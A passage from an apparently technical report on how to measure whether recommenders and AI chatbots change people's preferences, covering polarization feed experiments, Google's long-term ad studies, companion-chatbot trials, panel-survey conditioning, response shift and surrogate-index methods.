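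On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. All five estimates were in the direction of less polarization, but only two were statistically significant on their own, those for adding news (0.044 standard deviations) and for promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042). People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

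This experiment cannot measure natural preference change, because the control group kept the platforms' own algorithms. It could test whether a model can predict preferences under unfamiliar policies, which a designer needs when the platform has never run the baseline policy. But the effects were so small that a model predicting no effect from any of the policies would be wrong by less than 0.05 standard deviations in every case. A model's success would be weak evidence unless its predictions were more accurate than that.

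Stray and colleagues received 16,823 survey responses at sign-up, 5,700 in the week before the November election and 3,739 in the week before the January inauguration. They suspect that the effect they measured would neither grow nor fade if the new rankings continued. In industry experience, they say, users take about three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm, and participants had used the new feeds for longer than that by the end.

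This argument is plausible but indirect. The three-month figure is about how users adjust to a platform, and feelings about political parties may change on a different schedule. Three of the five alternatives also started late because of technical delays. Comparing the effects in November and January would be a more direct check, but a 50% increase in the effect between those surveys would be only about 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small to detect with a few thousand answers.

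The size of the effect is some evidence of an early response. An experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which Stray and colleagues use as a comparison, narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points in ten days. But it moved posts expressing hostility toward the other party lower in the feed, which may work faster than adding news.

### Showing both groups the same thing

Choices from different menus are hard to compare (see the first section), so a fair test offers both groups the same menu. It can also show how much of a difference in behavior comes from changes in people and how much from the options they see.

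Suppose an app has two versions. Version B offers more political videos than version A, but everyone on the same version sees the same menu. After three months, the share of users who pick a political video depends on both their history and the version they see that day:

| | Version A today | Version B today |
|---|---|---|
| **Three months of A** | 20% | 40% |
| **Three months of B** | 27% | 50% |

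An ordinary comparison between people who always have A and people who always have B shows a difference of 30 points. Let $Y(h,m)$ be the share who pick a political video after history $h$ when they see menu $m$. Then

$$Y(B,B)-Y(A,A)=\underbrace{Y(B,B)-Y(A,B)}_{\text{change in people: }10}+\underbrace{Y(A,B)-Y(A,A)}_{\text{change in menu: }20}.$$

Only 10 of the 30 points come from a change in the people. If researchers compared the groups on version A instead, they would find a change of 7 points, because a menu with few political videos gives people fewer chances to act on a new interest. Both figures are correct, so a designer has to say in advance which menu the model's forecast is for.

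*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google made such comparisons to study ad blindness, users' tendency to ignore ads after seeing too many bad ones. The simplest method is a post-period. One group gets A and another gets B for several months, then both get A, and any remaining difference in how often they click comes from their histories. But researchers learn nothing until the treatment ends.

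Google's other method, called cookie-cookie-day, gives results while the experiment is still running. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognize a browser. One group of cookies gets B every day. Each day, Google also draws a new random group from a large pool that normally gets A, and gives that group B for the day. Both groups see B that day, but only the first has a long history with it. Comparing them every day shows how users change over time.

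In ten experiments with different numbers of ads and different rankings, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hohnhold and colleagues found that a simple curve described the change reasonably well:

$$L(t)=L_\infty\,(1-e^{-\lambda t}).$$

Here $L(t)$ is the change after time $t$, $L_\infty$ is the eventual change and $\lambda$ is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten experiments. The findings led Google to cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years.

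The curve also shows how much the claim of a settled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge depends on how quickly the effect builds up. If an effect counts as settled at 95 percent of its eventual size, one that settles in three months is at 98 percent after four months, but one that takes a year is at only 63 percent. The slower speed is plausible, because the effect of ads on listening in the Pandora experiment took more than a year to settle.

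Google measured these changes for whole populations, not for individual users. Its method shows that people changed, but not necessarily that their preferences did. A user who stops clicking on ads may want shoes as much as before but expect the ads to be useless. Researchers studying a video app could reduce this problem by describing every video clearly, so that people's choices depended less on what they had learned to expect.

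### Why personalization spoils the comparison

The same recommender can show people different menus because their past clicks affect what it offers. Suppose that after a year, Ana and her friend Carla, who was in the holdout group, both open the recommender on the same evening. Based on Ana's year of clicks, it offers her eight political videos out of ten, while Carla gets three. If both picked at random, Ana would choose politics 80 percent of the time and Carla 30 percent. A researcher could mistake this 50-point gap for a difference in what they want.

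*Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that personalization biases the cookie-cookie-day comparison in this way. It proposes experiments that also intervene in the personalization, to separate changes in the users from changes in what the system has learned about them.

For a recommender, the easiest solution is to stop personalizing during the test. The company could offer Ana, Carla and everyone else the same ten videos in the same order on one evening, and hide any labels based on earlier viewing. It could repeat this with several sets of videos to check that the result doesn't depend on a few particular ones.

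Moving everyone to X's chronological feed at the end of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment would not have shown whether the algorithm had caused a lasting change in people's values. The people who had switched the algorithm on would still have seen more conservative posts, so their different attitudes could have come from continued exposure. Researchers would need to show both groups the same posts for some time before surveying them again.

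### Chatbot trials

Several randomized trials of chatbots since 2025 have lasted weeks, and some measured preferences. In the month-long ChatGPT study by Shi and colleagues, described in the previous section, the share of people who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent among those assigned to personal conversations. Among those assigned to other topics, it went from 20.2 to 19.0 percent. Among those who could talk about anything, it rose from 24.9 to 34.4 percent.

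The groups already differed by 11 points before the month began, more than chance would usually produce with about 330 people in each. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analyzed only 981, mainly because others missed tasks or surveys. People who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have been especially likely to leave the group assigned to do so. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences, but this would not fully correct the result if those who left would also have changed differently from those who stayed.

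In two shorter experiments in the same paper, participants spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either a chatbot or a human stranger. Immediately afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI for a similar conversation in future, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. This is a large effect on a stated preference, but the researchers note that it could reflect the recent experience rather than a durable change.

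*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* followed preferences more closely. In this trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations so that some versions acted warm and sought a relationship with the user, while others were formal and distant. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

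Meanwhile, the warm versions made people more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 points on the same scale, and sadder when conversations ended. So people liked the warm versions less as the month went on but still came to want AI company more than users of the distant versions did. A preference-dynamics model would have to predict both ratings and intentions to capture these changes.

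The researchers also looked for people who became sadder about endings while liking the AI less. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a distant one, one more will show this pattern, a net difference between groups of about 4 percentage points. As the section on theory explained, the version could have changed whether a larger share of people showed the pattern, because the warm versions may also have prevented it in some people.

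Another 1,506 people talked to one of these versions only once. A month later, those who had used a warm version were not detectably more interested in AI companionship than those who had used a distant one. This suggests that lasting effects require repeated use, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to have either one conversation or a month of them.

Neither month-long trial had a group without AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared such a group with people who used the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks, but it measured people's social health and their relationships with others, not what they wanted. The two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues also kept some people away from AI but measured outcomes such as loneliness.

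| Trial | Length | Comparison | Measured preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, short experiments | 5 minutes | AI or a human stranger | Yes, immediately afterward |
| Shi and colleagues, ChatGPT study | 28 days | Different conversation topics | Yes, before and after |
| *Neural steering vectors* | 4 weeks | Warmer or more distant AI | Yes, repeatedly |
| *Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Replika or no AI | No, social health and relationships |
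| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | AI assistants or none | No, loneliness and social contact |

Longer observational studies do not replace withdrawal experiments. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who answered again after about a year had stopped using chatbots. Unlike people assigned to stop in an experiment, they chose to stop, perhaps because what they wanted had already changed.

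A trial could combine the best features of these studies by recruiting people who had never used a companion chatbot, giving one to a random half for several weeks, and surveying everyone's preferences before and after. At the end, both groups would have the same short conversation with an assistant that remembered nothing about them, then choose whether to spend the next half hour with it or with another person. The surveys would show whether the weeks of use had changed what people say they want, and this choice would show whether they had also changed what people do. Survey answers from the group without the chatbot would test a forecast of natural preference change, though only over those weeks.

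## Repeated preference surveys, and how they change the people surveyed

Panel surveys put the same questions to the same people at several dates, and some have records going back to 1968. A designer can test a preference-dynamics model on these records now, instead of waiting ten years for a new trial to show how people change over a decade. But repeated questioning can itself change what people want or what they report.

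### Backtesting on old surveys

Backtesting means having a model forecast something that has already happened. Suppose a panel survey asked the same people about their interests every year for ten years. The designer gives the model the answers from the first five years, has it forecast the answers from the last five, and scores the forecasts. Ziems and colleagues backtested language models this way by having them predict Americans' 2019 answers from earlier ones.

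The simplest baseline forecast is that everyone will repeat their latest answer. But answers contain noise, because people misread questions, click the wrong box or have a bad day. Suppose that nobody's preferences change, and that each answer is a fixed preference plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Repeating the latest answer then has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, because that answer and the next one both contain noise. Averaging the last two answers cancels some of the noise and lowers the error to $1.5\sigma^2$. A model could therefore cut the error by a quarter without predicting any preference change. A fair backtest should also compare the model with the average of each person's earlier answers.

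*Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, applies a similar standard to the British Household Panel Study. It measures how much better a model predicts held-out answers when the model allows attitudes to change systematically over time. The improvement was small across several questions.

Recent training text probably includes accounts of how public opinion moved after 2010, so asking a language model trained on it to forecast 2014 answers from 2010 answers partly tests recall. A clean backtest requires a model trained only on text from before the forecast date.

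### Telling lasting change from noise

Suppose a woman agrees with a statement in 2008 and disagrees with it in 2010. She may have changed her mind, or one of the answers may have been a slip. A third survey in 2012 helps distinguish the two, because if she changed her mind, she should still disagree.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a test. They compared two accounts of how a person arrives at an answer $y_t$ in wave $t$:

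$$\text{active updating: } y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t \qquad\qquad \text{settled dispositions: } y_t = U + v_t$$

Here $v_t$ stands for everything that influences the answer at that moment, and $U$ is a disposition the person already had when the survey began. Under active updating, influences accumulate. The 2010 answer then includes everything that shaped the 2008 answer, so the 2008 answer adds nothing to a forecast for 2012. Under settled dispositions, each influence fades before the next wave, and the two earlier answers are equally good guides to the third. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two accounts in one equation:

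$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\phi\, y_2 + (1-\phi)\, y_1].$$

The number $\beta$ measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and $\phi$ is the weight on the second. If dispositions are settled, $\phi$ is 0.5. It rises toward 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

They applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behavior from the General Social Survey, which followed three groups of American adults for four years each between 2006 and 2014. For 75 of the questions, equal weights fitted best, so there was no sign of lasting change. For most questions, $\phi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

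One question was whether abortion should be legal after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second waves. If all of these switches had been noise, about half of the switchers would have repeated their new answer in the third wave. (Someone who answers yes with probability $p$ is as likely to switch from no to yes as from yes to no. They then repeat the new answer with probability $p$ in the first case and $1-p$ in the second, which averages one half.) 147 people repeated it, compared with the expected 129. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1 percent, showed evidence of lasting change.

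That subtraction undercounts the people who really changed, because some of them are among the 129. If everyone who really changed kept their new answer, and half of the other switchers kept theirs by chance, then 37 people changed, which is still only 1.6 percent of the sample. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, no question showed lasting change in more than 5 percent of people, and twice that would still be a small minority.

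The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, where answers showed lasting change at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. Party affiliation also showed lasting change, as did habits such as churchgoing, which other people help to sustain. On some questions, including whether people considered themselves liberal or conservative, only those aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

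The test can miss a change that everyone shares. If everyone's answers rise by ten points, the rise changes $\alpha$ but not $\phi$. A designer should therefore also compare the average answers from wave to wave, in case an election or a recommender moved everybody in the same direction. Random errors in people's answers also push $\phi$ toward 0.5, which hides some of the lasting change.

### Later studies with longer records

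In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley analyzed the same questions with a method that tries to fit all three answers, not only the last. They treated each question in each group of respondents as a separate case, for a total of 536. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 percent of cases and active updating in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in all three groups for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun result is a reassuring check on the method, because a gun stays in the home until its owner gets rid of it.

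*Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture* (Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues, 2021) found the same general pattern among about 400 Germans who answered 47 questions three times. But the surveys were only two or three months apart, so people had little time to change.

Longer records show more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found that people keep changing in lasting ways during adulthood, though these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Lersch's estimates imply an average change of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

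Edelmann and colleagues argue that the dispute had become unproductive because both sides asked whether people change at all. They instead measured how much people change, using 609 questions from seven panels. After setting noise aside, they divided the remaining variation in answers into stable differences between people and change within people during the survey. Change within people made up 9.4 percent of this variation for the median question and 26 percent at most. This share usually fell when they dropped each person's last wave, so a longer survey of the same question generally reveals more change.

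These results mean that a forecast of no lasting change will be hard to beat over a year or two, at least for political and social attitudes. They apply less clearly to tastes. Kiley and Vaisey note that their data do not cover things like styles of music, and the young listeners studied by Ungruh and colleagues moved far from their early tastes within five years. Settled attitudes may also shift under a new influence. The surveys measured change under the conditions of the time, which did not include an AI assistant that talked to people every day.

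### Records from before widespread AI use

That absence also makes the old surveys valuable. Nobody in a panel from the 1990s used an AI assistant, had friends who used one, or read articles that one had written. The records show how preferences changed naturally in a whole society without AI assistants, which no holdout group can show today. For recommenders, the period without exposure ended earlier, since many people in the later panels used social media.

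But the conditions that produced those records no longer exist. Someone who avoids AI today still lives among people who use it, so the old surveys describe a different baseline from the one a company could give a holdout group now. The pace of change also depends on the period. Between 2006 and 2014, many Americans changed their views on gay marriage, while support for legal marijuana grew mainly because younger people with different views replaced older ones. A model fitted to those years might wrongly predict the same patterns for the 2020s.

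A designer can measure how quickly a model goes out of date by fitting it to surveys from the 1990s and testing it on the 2000s and then the 2010s. If its errors grow with each decade, its forecasts for the 2020s should have wide error margins. But the arrival of AI may change preferences more abruptly than anything in the old data, so a model that passes should still be tested on a current holdout group.

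### How answering questions changes people

Panel conditioning is a change in people's answers or attitudes caused by earlier surveys. *Do Response Effects Change Over Time?* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three mechanisms: reflection, social desirability and shortcuts. Suppose Carla, Ana's friend in the holdout group, gets a monthly survey about her interest in politics.

The questions may make Carla reflect. She notices political news that she would once have ignored, and after a few months she really is more interested in politics. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025), which examines whether attitude change in panel surveys is real or a result of repeated interviewing, calls this the cognitive stimulus hypothesis. Reflection can also make her views firmer without changing them. Her answers would then become more consistent, and so easier for a model to predict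 than those of someone who had never been surveyed.

A respondent may also learn shortcuts. If she discovers that saying yes brings up five more questions, she may start saying no. Or she may repeat what she said last time. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) investigated how well people remember their answers after four months, because remembered answers can make a survey look more reliable than it is.

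Repeated surveys could weaken or strengthen social desirability, the pull toward answers that other people would approve of. As Carla comes to trust the company running the survey, she may admit to unpopular opinions. But she may also come to feel that she belongs to the panel and want to make a good impression.

Finally, a survey can change what people do. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues describe a study in which Bach and Eckman used government records to compare participants in a German employment survey with similar people outside it. Unemployed participants became more likely to join job programs, and each further interview strengthened the effect.

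Reflection and new habits change Carla's actual preferences, so even a perfect measurement of them would no longer show natural change. A better measurement could correct for shortcuts and social desirability, because these change only her answers.

### Evidence on the size of the problem

Researchers disagree about how much to worry that repeated surveys change the people surveyed. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Warren and Halpern-Manners, 2012) argues that social scientists should worry more, because they usually assume that measuring people leaves them unchanged. If that assumption is false, researchers may misjudge how much people change and who changes.

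*Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (2013), by Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, is more reassuring. It compared experienced and new survey respondents on difficult questions about attitudes and preferences. New respondents chose "don't know" significantly more often, but among people who gave an answer, experience had no systematic effect on the preferences they reported. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (2024), by Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, reports that the Pew Research Center also found no evidence of bias in its American panel's estimates of news consumption, political discussion, party support or voting. Joining the panel did slightly increase the share of people who said they were registered to vote.

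Pennay and colleagues also studied the Life in Australia panel. They followed 1,333 people who answered the same survey every July from 2018 to 2021, and chose 13 questions on which people might feel pressure to give a particular answer. Most were about immigration, and the rest were about discrimination and inequality. On a scale where higher numbers mean more socially desirable answers, the average rose from 3.28 to 3.39. Between the first and last surveys, 42.5 percent of people moved toward socially desirable answers on balance and 22.5 percent moved away from them.

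This could be panel conditioning, but the study had no comparison group of people who answered only once, and Pennay and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes may really have changed. The timing favors real change, since most of the rise came between July 2020 and July 2021, during the pandemic. By 2018, nearly all of these people had also been on the panel since it started, 17 survey waves earlier, so any effect of joining should already have happened.

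A randomized experiment can separate the two explanations. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) reports one from the German Internet Panel, whose members normally get a survey every two months. In March 2020, the researchers invited 5,598 randomly chosen members to an extra survey about the pandemic every week for 16 weeks. The other 799 kept to the normal schedule. The researchers then ran 112 tests comparing the two groups' answers to the regular surveys over the next year and a half.

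| Subject of the question | Tests | Significant differences | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mentioned by name | 22 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Other topics from the weekly surveys | 29 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Unrelated topics | 61 | 7 | 3.1 |

Only five of the 21 differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds and applied a strict correction for running many tests. Four of the five were about the pandemic. People who took the weekly surveys felt less personally threatened by COVID-19 (by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale) and thought they were less likely to catch it. Yet they were more concerned about it in general, and more of them wanted state governments to have greater powers in a pandemic. They also reported feeling less depressed.

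Cornesse and colleagues are too reassuring when they conclude that conditioning is a minor problem and that most of the 21 differences probably arose by chance. Chance alone would produce about six, although the tests are not independent and three of the differences come from one repeated question. The correction for multiple testing limits the risk of even one false positive, so it also discards many real effects. Even if everyone had answered, there were only 799 people on the normal schedule, so a test would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations without the correction and 0.16 with it. The corrected test could easily have missed an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which is the size of the effect of switching on X's algorithm.

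The experiment may also have exaggerated some effects. The main comparison left out people who were invited to the weekly surveys but never took one. Those who did take them may already have been more concerned about the pandemic, and adjusting for age or education would not remove that difference. As a check, the researchers also compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, which avoids this problem.

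Everyone in the experiment was already used to surveys, since even the newest members had received ten regular invitations. The experiment therefore measured the effect of extra surveys on experienced respondents, but a company's holdout members would mostly be answering questions about their preferences for the first time.

### When the effects appear

In theory, conditioning should be strongest between a person's first and second surveys, when surveys are close together, and on subjects the person has rarely thought about. Someone who has argued about politics for years has little left to discover from a survey about it, but may have more to discover from one about why they watch cooking videos if they have never considered the question. Researchers therefore seem to need particular caution when surveying people about everyday tastes.

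The evidence is mixed on when these effects appear and how long they last. Cornesse and colleagues describe one experiment in which asking about drunk driving and petty theft made people more likely to report them a month later, but not a year later. In another, asking about smoking, drinking and drugs made people less likely to report them, even after a year. In the German pandemic experiment, the five strongest differences all appeared after the weekly surveys ended, four within about six months and one after more than a year. But different questions were asked at different times, so this does not show that the effects were delayed.

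A designer therefore cannot assume that a long gap between surveys removes the problem, or that conditioning always pushes answers in the same direction.

### Bias in the forecast and in the treatment effect

Suppose a company randomly assigns new users to the holdout or exposed group. Within each group, it also randomly decides whether to ask people about their interest in politics only in December or every month. The average scores in December, on a scale from 0 to 100, are:

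| | Asked once | Asked monthly |
|---|---|---|
| **Holdout group** | 50 | 54 |
| **Exposed group** | 56 | 60 |
| **Treatment effect** | 6 | 6 |

Monthly surveys raise the score by 4 points in both groups, so the treatment effect is 6 points whether users are asked monthly or once. But monthly surveys do bias the forecast of natural preference change. Suppose a separate random sample of new users averaged 48 in January. Over the year, interest rose by 2 points among holdout members asked once, but by 6 among those asked monthly. The monthly survey therefore inflates the estimate of the natural December score by 4 points and triples the apparent change.

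If the company had only the monthly surveys, a model that correctly forecast 50 would look wrong, and one that forecast 54 would look exactly right. This error could weaken a safeguard by understating the recommender's effect. Most exposed users are never surveyed, and their average is 56. If the company took 54 as their natural score, it would conclude that the recommender had moved them by 2 points, when it actually moved them by 6.

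Backtests have the same weakness. A designer might fit a model to one half of an old panel and test it on the other half, but everyone in both halves took the surveys, so a model that has learned their effect will pass.

Now suppose that exposed users asked monthly score 57 instead of 60. Perhaps the recommender already makes them think about politics, so the surveys add only 1 point. The treatment effect among people asked monthly is then 3 points, half of its true size. In general, if $Y(g,s)$ is the average score of group $g$ under survey schedule $s$,

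$$\text{bias in the natural score} = Y(\text{holdout, monthly}) - Y(\text{holdout, once}),$$

$$\text{bias in the effect} = [Y(\text{exposed, monthly}) - Y(\text{exposed, once})] - [Y(\text{holdout, monthly}) - Y(\text{holdout, once})].$$

Any effect of surveys on the holdout group distorts a forecast of natural change, but surveys distort the estimated treatment effect only if they affect the holdout group and exposed users differently. A model of natural change is therefore usually more vulnerable to this bias than an estimate of a treatment effect, although the reverse is true if surveys change only exposed users. Natural change is also small. If attitudes typically move by 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, a survey effect of 0.05 would be very hard to detect, yet about 70% as large as a decade of natural change.

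### Reducing the bias

The most direct remedy is to survey different people each time. The company could divide the holdout group at random into twelve parts and question one part each month, so that nobody answers twice. The monthly averages would show how the group's preferences change without the effect of repeated questions, which is enough to test the population claim. The surveys can also test forecasts for individuals if the model bases them on viewing records, because scoring a forecast requires only one answer per person.

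Fresh samples, however, lose the precision gained by surveying people at sign-up, and they quickly use up the people available to survey when only a few percent respond. They also cannot show whether a person's change lasted, since the three-wave test needs three answers from the same person.

A single survey that asks people how they have changed may overstate the change. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that asking people whether a news event changed their attitude exaggerates the event's effect.

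If the designer needs repeated answers, the company can vary the number of surveys at random, as in the example. It should assign everyone a schedule before their first survey and include everyone assigned in the analysis, whether or not they answered every time. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the company needs about 390 answers per schedule to detect the 4-point effect in the holdout group. It needs about 1,400 in each of the four groups to detect the 3-point distortion of the treatment effect, because that distortion is a difference between two differences. The company can then correct its forecasts for the effect of frequent surveys, but it still cannot learn from surveys alone how people would have answered if nobody had ever asked them anything.

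Shorter surveys may help too, because a single question about politics among several on other subjects gives people less reason to reflect than twenty questions on politics. But one question is a noisier measure. When Kiley and Vaisey combined related questions into a single score, people's answers became more consistent over time, while the estimated amount of lasting change stayed about the same. A compromise is to ask each person one question chosen at random from a larger set, which keeps the surveys short and still covers the whole set across the group.

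Paid choices, like the offers of money to leave Facebook, should reduce shortcuts and social desirability bias, but they do not prevent reflection. Carrying out the choice can also change people, since someone paid to spend a month away from Facebook is no longer an ordinary user. Repeated measurements should therefore use low-stakes choices, such as which of two videos to watch next.

Behavioral measures, such as what people pick when both groups see the same menu, avoid questions. People who do not notice the test have no reason to reflect on it or to try to make a good impression, though their picks are still open to interpretation.

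Behavior is also the only outcome the company can observe in people it has never surveyed, so it can reveal effects that surveys can't. If randomly chosen holdout members who got monthly questions about politics later pick more political videos than members who got none, the surveys changed their behavior. Bach and Eckman used government records for the same purpose. If the two groups pick the same videos but survey answers vary with how many surveys people have taken, the surveys have probably changed how people answer more than what they want.

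A practical design would give most holdout members one short survey at the end, give a smaller random group repeated surveys, and show everyone the same menu on a few evenings. The single surveys would test the forecast, and the repeated ones would show how individuals change.

### When the scale changes its meaning

People can come to use a scale differently even if they answer honestly and surveys have not influenced them. Researchers call this response shift. Pennay and colleagues list a related difficulty, variation in how people translate opinions into ratings, among the possible reasons for the changes they observed.

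Suppose Ana rates her interest in politics from 0 to 10, where 10 means as interested as the keenest person she can think of. In January, her interest is 6 units and that person is her uncle, at 10 units, so she answers 6. By December, her interest has risen to 8 units, but the app has introduced her to activists, the keenest of whom is at 16 units. She now answers 5, so her rating has fallen even though her interest has risen.

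None of the remedies for panel conditioning would correct this if they still relied on the same rating, because Ana would give the same 5 even if no one had asked her before December. Random assignment does not solve it either, because the recommender changed whom Ana compares herself with. Holdout members who never encountered the activists still compare themselves with people like her uncle, so equal ratings in the two groups would mean different levels of interest.

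The thing a question asks about can also change between waves. The General Social Survey asks how much confidence people have in the executive branch of the federal government. In the group surveyed from 2008 to 2012, the presidency passed from Bush to Obama between the first and second waves, and Kiley and Vaisey found a $\phi$ of 0.95, which indicates much lasting change. In the group surveyed from 2010 to 2014, when Obama was president throughout, $\phi$ was 0.57. Many people in the earlier group may have kept the same political preferences but been judging a different president.

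Researchers can check for a shifting scale by describing a fictional person and asking respondents to rate that person too. If the description fits someone with 8 units of interest, Ana would rate that person 8 in January and 5 in December. Her own rating falls from 6 to 5, but she goes from two points below the fictional person to level with them, which correctly shows that her interest grew. This works only if she understands the description the same way both times and applies the same standard to the fictional person as to herself.

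Concrete questions depend less on such standards. A survey could ask Ana how many evenings last week she watched something political, or have her choose between two specific videos, instead of asking her to rate her interest. The answers would cover less of what she cares about, but a model's forecast of them would be easier to check.

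## Short-term measures used to predict long-term preferences

A holdout group can test a one-year forecast only after a year. Most platforms instead run an experiment for a week or two and predict its long-term result from a surrogate, a short-term measure used in place of an outcome that hasn't been observed yet. If surrogates worked for preferences, a designer could check a preference-dynamics model in weeks.

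### How a surrogate index works

Suppose the company behind Ana's video app tests a new recommender and wants to know how satisfied people will be with the app after a year, on a scale from 0 to 10. It has records of last year's users, whose satisfaction it measured after two weeks and again after a year. It also has two weeks of data from the new experiment. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to combine the two:

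1. Using last year's records, the company fits a formula that predicts satisfaction after a year from satisfaction after two weeks, any other early measures, and background facts such as age.
2. It applies the formula to everyone in the new experiment. The predicted score is that person's surrogate index.
3. It subtracts the average index of people with the old recommender from the average index of people with the new one.

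Let $S$ be the early measures, $X$ the background facts and $Y$ the long-term outcome, and let $W$ be 1 for people with the new recommender and 0 for the rest. The index is $\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$, estimated from the past records, and the predicted treatment effect is

$$E[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0].$$

If the formula is linear, this means multiplying the effect on each early measure by that measure's weight and adding the results.

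The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions. In the table, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", the vertical bar means "among people with the same", and $D$ records whether a person comes from the past data or the new experiment.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Nothing about the users influenced which recommender they got. | $W \perp (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1))$ |
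| Surrogacy | The recommender affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures, so once we know those, knowing which recommender a person had tells us nothing more. | $W \perp Y \mid S, X$ |
| Comparability | People with the same early measures and background have the same long-term outcomes in the past data as in the experiment. | $D \perp Y \mid S, X$ |

The company can guarantee the first assumption by tossing a coin to decide which recommender each person gets. Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets cannot refute the three assumptions together, because neither dataset records both a person's recommender and their long-term outcome.

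Athey and colleagues tried the method on an experiment whose long-term results were already known. In the 1980s, California offered a job-assistance program called GAIN to randomly chosen welfare recipients, and researchers followed the participants in the experiment for nine years. In Riverside, the program raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside data, built an index from data on 13,725 people at three other sites, and used it to predict the Riverside result.

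| Quarters of Riverside data used | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index estimated the program's average effect over nine years to within 0.3 points, seven and a half years before the full data were available. The effect over those six quarters alone would have been a poor guide, since the program's benefits faded. But this was a favorable case, because the early measures and the outcome came from the same kind of employment records, and the first six quarters made up a sixth of the nine-year average.

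Athey and colleagues had the later data, so they could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of early measures, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability did fail, since Riverside participants worked about 1 percentage point less than people elsewhere with the same early records. This had little effect on the estimate, probably because a gap that is the same for people with and without the program cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. Surrogacy mattered more, because without it the same six quarters would have been consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

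### How the prediction can get the sign wrong

Suppose the new recommender raises satisfaction after two weeks by 0.2 points. Among last year's users, each extra point of early satisfaction went with 0.5 extra points after a year, so the index predicts a gain of 0.10. But the new recommender also gradually narrows what people watch. They get bored, which a survey after two weeks is too early to detect, and this lowers their satisfaction after a year by 0.15 points. The true effect is

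$$0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.15 = -0.05.$$

The company would launch a recommender that makes people less satisfied. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with better long-term outcomes but worsens the long-term outcome itself. Testing more people would only shrink the margin of error around 0.10 and make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

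More early measures might help. If the company also recorded how varied each person's viewing was, the index could account for some of the coming boredom. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason.

However, an early measure can mislead even when it captures every path. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a short example, which we can apply to viewing time. Let $U$ be a person's free time, and let $W$ be 1 if they have the new recommender and 0 if not. Suppose that early viewing is $S = W + U$ and later viewing is $Y = S + U$, all in hours. The new recommender adds an hour of early viewing and affects later viewing only through that hour, so its true long-term effect is one hour. But last year's users all had $W=0$, so $S=U$ and $Y=2S$. Among them, people with more free time watched more on both occasions, so each extra hour of early viewing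 went with two hours later. The index therefore predicts a gain of two hours.

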